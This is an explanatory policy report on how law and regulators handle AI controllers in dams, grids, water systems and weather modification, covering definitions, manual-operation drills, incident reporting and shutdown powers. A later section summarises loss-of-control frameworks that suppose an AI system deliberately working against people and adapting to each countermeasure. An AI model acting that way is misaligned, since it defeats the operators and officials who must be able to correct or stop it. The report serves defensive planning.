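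The draft dates from May 2026, and in July the European Union's legislators changed the definition of "safety component" that it relies on. A safety component is now one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The definition excludes AI that people use solely for purposes such as convenience or optimising performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

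Whether a learned controller that regulates a reservoir's only gate counts as a safety component depends on which text is applied. Its purpose is to save water, so it resembles the optimisation tools that the draft leaves out, according to McCann FitzGerald. Recital 55, an explanatory note in the original Act, also suggests that it is not a safety component, because it describes safety components of infrastructure as things the system can function without. But if the controller fails in a storm, the dam may overflow, which meets the new definition. The new definition is the better guide because it is part of the law itself and, like the engineers' safety standards, depends on what happens when the controller fails.

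### Would a storm surge barrier be covered?

BOS, the computer that closes the Maeslant barrier, may not be an AI system in the legal sense, because Recital 12 of the EU AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The question is not fully settled, because the 2026 regulation lists expert systems among the types of AI that assessors may handle, and BOS applies experts' rules to its own simulations of the water.

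If Rijkswaterstaat replaced BOS with a learned controller, that doubt would disappear. The new controller would also be a safety component by any ordinary reading, since its purpose is to prevent floods. The difficulty is that the list of sectors includes water supply and road traffic but not flood protection or shipping.

The nearest example is the system that links water levels to lock management, which the Commission counts because it protects roads. An AI system at the Eastern Scheldt barrier might qualify for the same reason, since the barrier carries a main road, but that reasoning wouldn't cover the Maeslant barrier, which has no road. It would be odd for the Act's coverage to depend on the danger to drivers rather than the danger to people who live behind the barrier.

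The 2022 directive also doesn't list flood defence as a separate sector, although a government might designate Rijkswaterstaat for its work on roads. The Commission could close the gap without a new law, because Article 7 of the AI Act lets it add uses within the areas already listed, which include critical infrastructure. The EU's machinery rules might also cover a learned safety component in the machinery that moves the doors. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to those rules by August 2028.

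Weather control is even further from being covered. A program that chose where to weaken a typhoon would have a safety purpose but would belong to none of the listed areas. One that chose clouds for seeding might loosely belong to the supply of water, but its purpose would be to increase the yield of water, and a poor choice of cloud would put nobody in danger.

### Advice from agencies and regulators

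The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is still the most specific advice on intervention. They recommend ways to bypass the AI, thresholds for when to stop using it, and an inventory of every AI component and everything that relies on one. Where AI changes the control logic, they advise building in points at which a person has to step in, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a second sensor. They also want each organisation to decide in advance who is responsible for what, and state that humans remain responsible for functional safety.

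This voluntary guidance could still gain force indirectly. A regulator can copy it into a licence, a utility can write it into a purchase contract, and a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

In 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) added guidance on AI agents, which is also advisory. NIST has been working on a critical-infrastructure version of its voluntary AI risk framework.

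Sector regulators have also mostly relied on existing rules. In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published considerations for AI in nuclear applications. In 2025 Ofgem, the British energy regulator, issued guidance on the ethical use of AI. Neither document created new duties, so companies in both sectors remain bound by rules written for equipment in general. Rules about what operators must be able to do still apply when a controller uses AI, which narrows the gap.

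### Rules that make people practise

Since 2012 the US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) has required pipeline operators with control rooms to test their plan for operating the pipeline manually every calendar year, with no more than 15 months between tests. They must test any backup SCADA system on the same schedule.

The rule's wording might let a company comply without moving a valve by hand. It requires operators to test an internal communication plan that provides "adequate means for manual operation", which a company might do by checking only that everyone can reach everyone else.

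PHMSA has still used the rule. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, shut down its pipeline after criminals attacked its business computers, and petrol stations in several states ran out of fuel. A year later PHMSA proposed fines of nearly $1 million for alleged violations found in inspections, most of which began before the attack. It alleged that Colonial had not properly prepared for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had made the disruption worse.

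Other American sectors have duties of very different strength.

| Sector | What operators must do | How often | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas pipelines | Test the plan for manual operation and any backup SCADA | Every year | PHMSA |
| High-voltage grid | Show that they can switch to backup control facilities within two hours, and run on them for at least two hours | Every year | NERC and FERC |
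| Nuclear power stations | Let only licensed operators handle the reactor's controls; be able to shut down from outside the control room | At all times | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Hydropower dams under federal licence | Open each spillway gate | Every year | FERC |
| Drinking water, for systems serving more than 3,300 people | Assess the risks and write an emergency plan | Every five years | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |

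The grid rule is the best model because it requires staff to run the network from the backup centre for a stated time and record how long the switch took. However, it tests only the loss of a control centre. If the backup centre runs the same learned software, passing the test every year would not show that the network could cope with a fault in that software. The dam rule tests whether a gate can move, but not whether anyone could decide when to move it without the automatic controller.

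The duty is weakest for drinking water. This federal law places no duty on a town of 3,000 people, and a larger town can meet its duty with a document. A rule modeled on the one for pipelines would require each utility to disconnect its automatic controller once a year, run the process without it for a few hours, and send the regulator the results. Small systems may need such a rule most, because they have the fewest people who could do the work by hand.

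### Cost and delay

Companies object that rules of this kind cost too much and take effect before anyone knows how to comply. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked the EU to pause the main duties of the AI Act for two years. Legislators accepted much of the argument. The EU says it postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities that would check it. It concluded that keeping the old date would have raised costs without good reason.

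Consumer and digital rights groups replied that the delay leaves people unprotected while companies keep installing the systems. Both sides have a point. An engineer can't show that a controller meets a standard nobody has written, and a company that guesses the requirements wrong pays for the compliance work twice. But each month of delay also adds to the number of systems that the exemption for existing types will cover.

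A better objection is that the high-risk label could reduce safety, because a company may decide to go without a program that looks for anomalies on the grid and then monitor the grid less well. This is a reason to keep the category narrow, as long as it includes the controllers that can do harm by themselves. The Commission's draft examples do nearly the opposite, since they include several monitoring programs but no program that runs a pump or a gate.

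In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the agency had skipped the proper procedure and that small towns would bear the cost. The EPA withdrew the instruction that October.

Cost is a much weaker objection to a yearly rehearsal. A utility that sends two people to each of 30 remote sites for a day uses 60 working days a year, or about a quarter of one full-time job. Utilities also don't have to wait for European standards on AI before holding a rehearsal, because staff only need to show that they can run the pumps.

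### Reporting failures

Several laws require organisations to report failures to regulators, but each law covers different organisations and different kinds of event.

| Rule | Who reports | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU NIS 2 directive on cybersecurity | Larger organisations in energy, water and other sectors | A significant incident in their networks or computers | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
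| NERC standard EOP-004 | US grid operators | Complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre for 30 minutes | 24 hours, or the end of the next business day |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | Among others, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The word "irreversible" excludes many disruptions. Staff at the Polish heat and power plant had their locked controllers running again within hours, so even if an AI system had caused that lockout, the disruption would hardly have qualified. (The Act sets separate deadlines for deaths, serious injuries and serious damage to property.) The NERC standard is more useful because it counts any complete loss of view or control that lasts half an hour, whatever the cause and whether or not customers notice. A 2022 US law will require many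 infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours once CISA's final rule takes effect, but it won't cover a model that drifts without any attack.

The larger gap is that these rules don't count near misses, such as when an operator overrides a learned controller in time. Other utilities with the same controller would want to know about these events, and airlines have reported their own near misses for decades. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and potential incidents, which could include near misses.

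### Who can order a controller off?

The utility's own staff can usually intervene if they aren't locked out. On the American grid, a regional reliability coordinator can also give instructions that grid operators must follow unless doing so would be unsafe, physically impossible or illegal. The coordinator can give these instructions as quickly as making a phone call, whatever caused the problem.

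Governments have slower or narrower powers. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can order a company to correct or withdraw a dangerous system, and can give it up to 15 working days to comply. This procedure suits faulty products but would be too slow to help during a storm. In the United States, the Secretary of Energy can order emergency measures on the grid after the President declares a grid security emergency, which the law defines mainly as a malicious electronic or physical attack or a geomagnetic storm. If a learned controller malfunctioned because its model had drifted, that definition would not cover it, and the Secretary would have to use another power.

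Plans for responding to a general-purpose AI that acts outside anyone's control are at an earlier stage. Somani and colleagues found that governments lack a shared way to recognise such an event, and that nobody has set clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. They want developers to set up escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends different responses depending on why control was lost. If it was lost by accident, for example because many automatic systems interacted too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-outs prepared in advance, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If an AI system is deliberately working against people, he recommends measures that officials authorise step by step, because such a system would adapt to each one.

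| Severity | After an accident | Against a hostile AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches; isolation; human checkpoints | Closer monitoring; isolating selected systems |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks; denying the AI computing power |
| Class 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage |

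Most of these measures would affect utilities. Splitting up a national network could cut the links between control rooms and remote sites, as the attackers did to the Polish wind farms. Shutting down power would deliberately cause, on a larger scale, the kind of outage that killed people in Texas in 2021. Gruetzemacher acknowledges such harms and argues that officials are more likely to authorise the measures when necessary if they know the harm will be manageable. He therefore wants more resilient supplies of food, medicine and power. A waterworks that can run by hand for a week, without the internet, would also make the harm more manageable.

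No one has tested his proposed framework in an exercise. It leaves out how to detect and confirm the event, and Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on the best warning signs. It also proposes physical rapid-shutdown controls for energy infrastructure, which would attract attackers, as any stop command does. The circuit-breakers are the most practical part because an operator can install one at a single site, and it works the same way whether the cause is a rogue agent, a drifting model or a bad update.

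### Weather and climate

The main treaty on changing the environment is the ENMOD convention, in force since 1978. It bans member countries from using environmental modification as a weapon against one another if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators understood "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres, and a typhoon controller like the one that Sawada and colleagues simulated could easily affect an area that large. But the convention covers only military or other hostile use and explicitly does not restrict peaceful use. If a country weakened a typhoon to save its own coast and the storm then struck a neighbour, the neighbour could complain to the UN Security Council under the convention only by claiming that the act was hostile.

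In 2010, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity came closer to a general restraint by calling on governments to allow no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. They made an exception for small, controlled studies, and have since reaffirmed the decision. It isn't legally binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. Because the decision is meant to prevent programmes from starting, it doesn't cover how to supervise or stop them.

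American federal law requires people who plan to modify the weather in the United States to provide information, and little else. Under a 1971 act, they must normally notify NOAA at least ten days beforehand and report on the work afterwards, or risk a fine of up to $10,000. NOAA collects the reports but can't refuse or halt a project.

Some states have banned the release of substances meant to affect the weather, temperature or sunlight, including Tennessee in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. In Florida, offenders face up to five years in prison. These laws can stop a company from releasing particles in the state, but particles released elsewhere will still drift over it. Western states such as Idaho and Utah, by contrast, pay for cloud seeding.

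No body has authority over a global SAI controller, and existing institutions each cover only part of the subject. Countries control their own airspace, and the country where an aircraft is registered is responsible for it over the open sea. The climate treaties cover greenhouse gases, and the Montreal Protocol covers a list of substances that destroy ozone. The Security Council could issue binding orders, but only if it found a threat to peace and none of its five permanent members used a veto. In 2024 governments at the UN Environment Assembly couldn't agree even to set up a group of experts on the subject, and Switzerland withdrew its proposal for one.

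A country that suffered a drought could appeal to the general duty of states not to damage their neighbours' environment. It would have to prove that the programme had caused the drought, which could take decades of measurements.

This does no harm while nobody runs a large programme, and some governments prefer it because rules for SAI might make SAI look acceptable. It would matter as soon as someone started one. Suppose the company that runs the controller is in one country, the aircraft are registered in another, and the particles come from a factory in a third. Each government could halt its own part within days by seizing the computers, grounding the fleet or closing the factory, which could cause a termination shock. None could order the other two to keep going while the programme wound down over 50 years, so existing law provides no way to order a safe shutdown.
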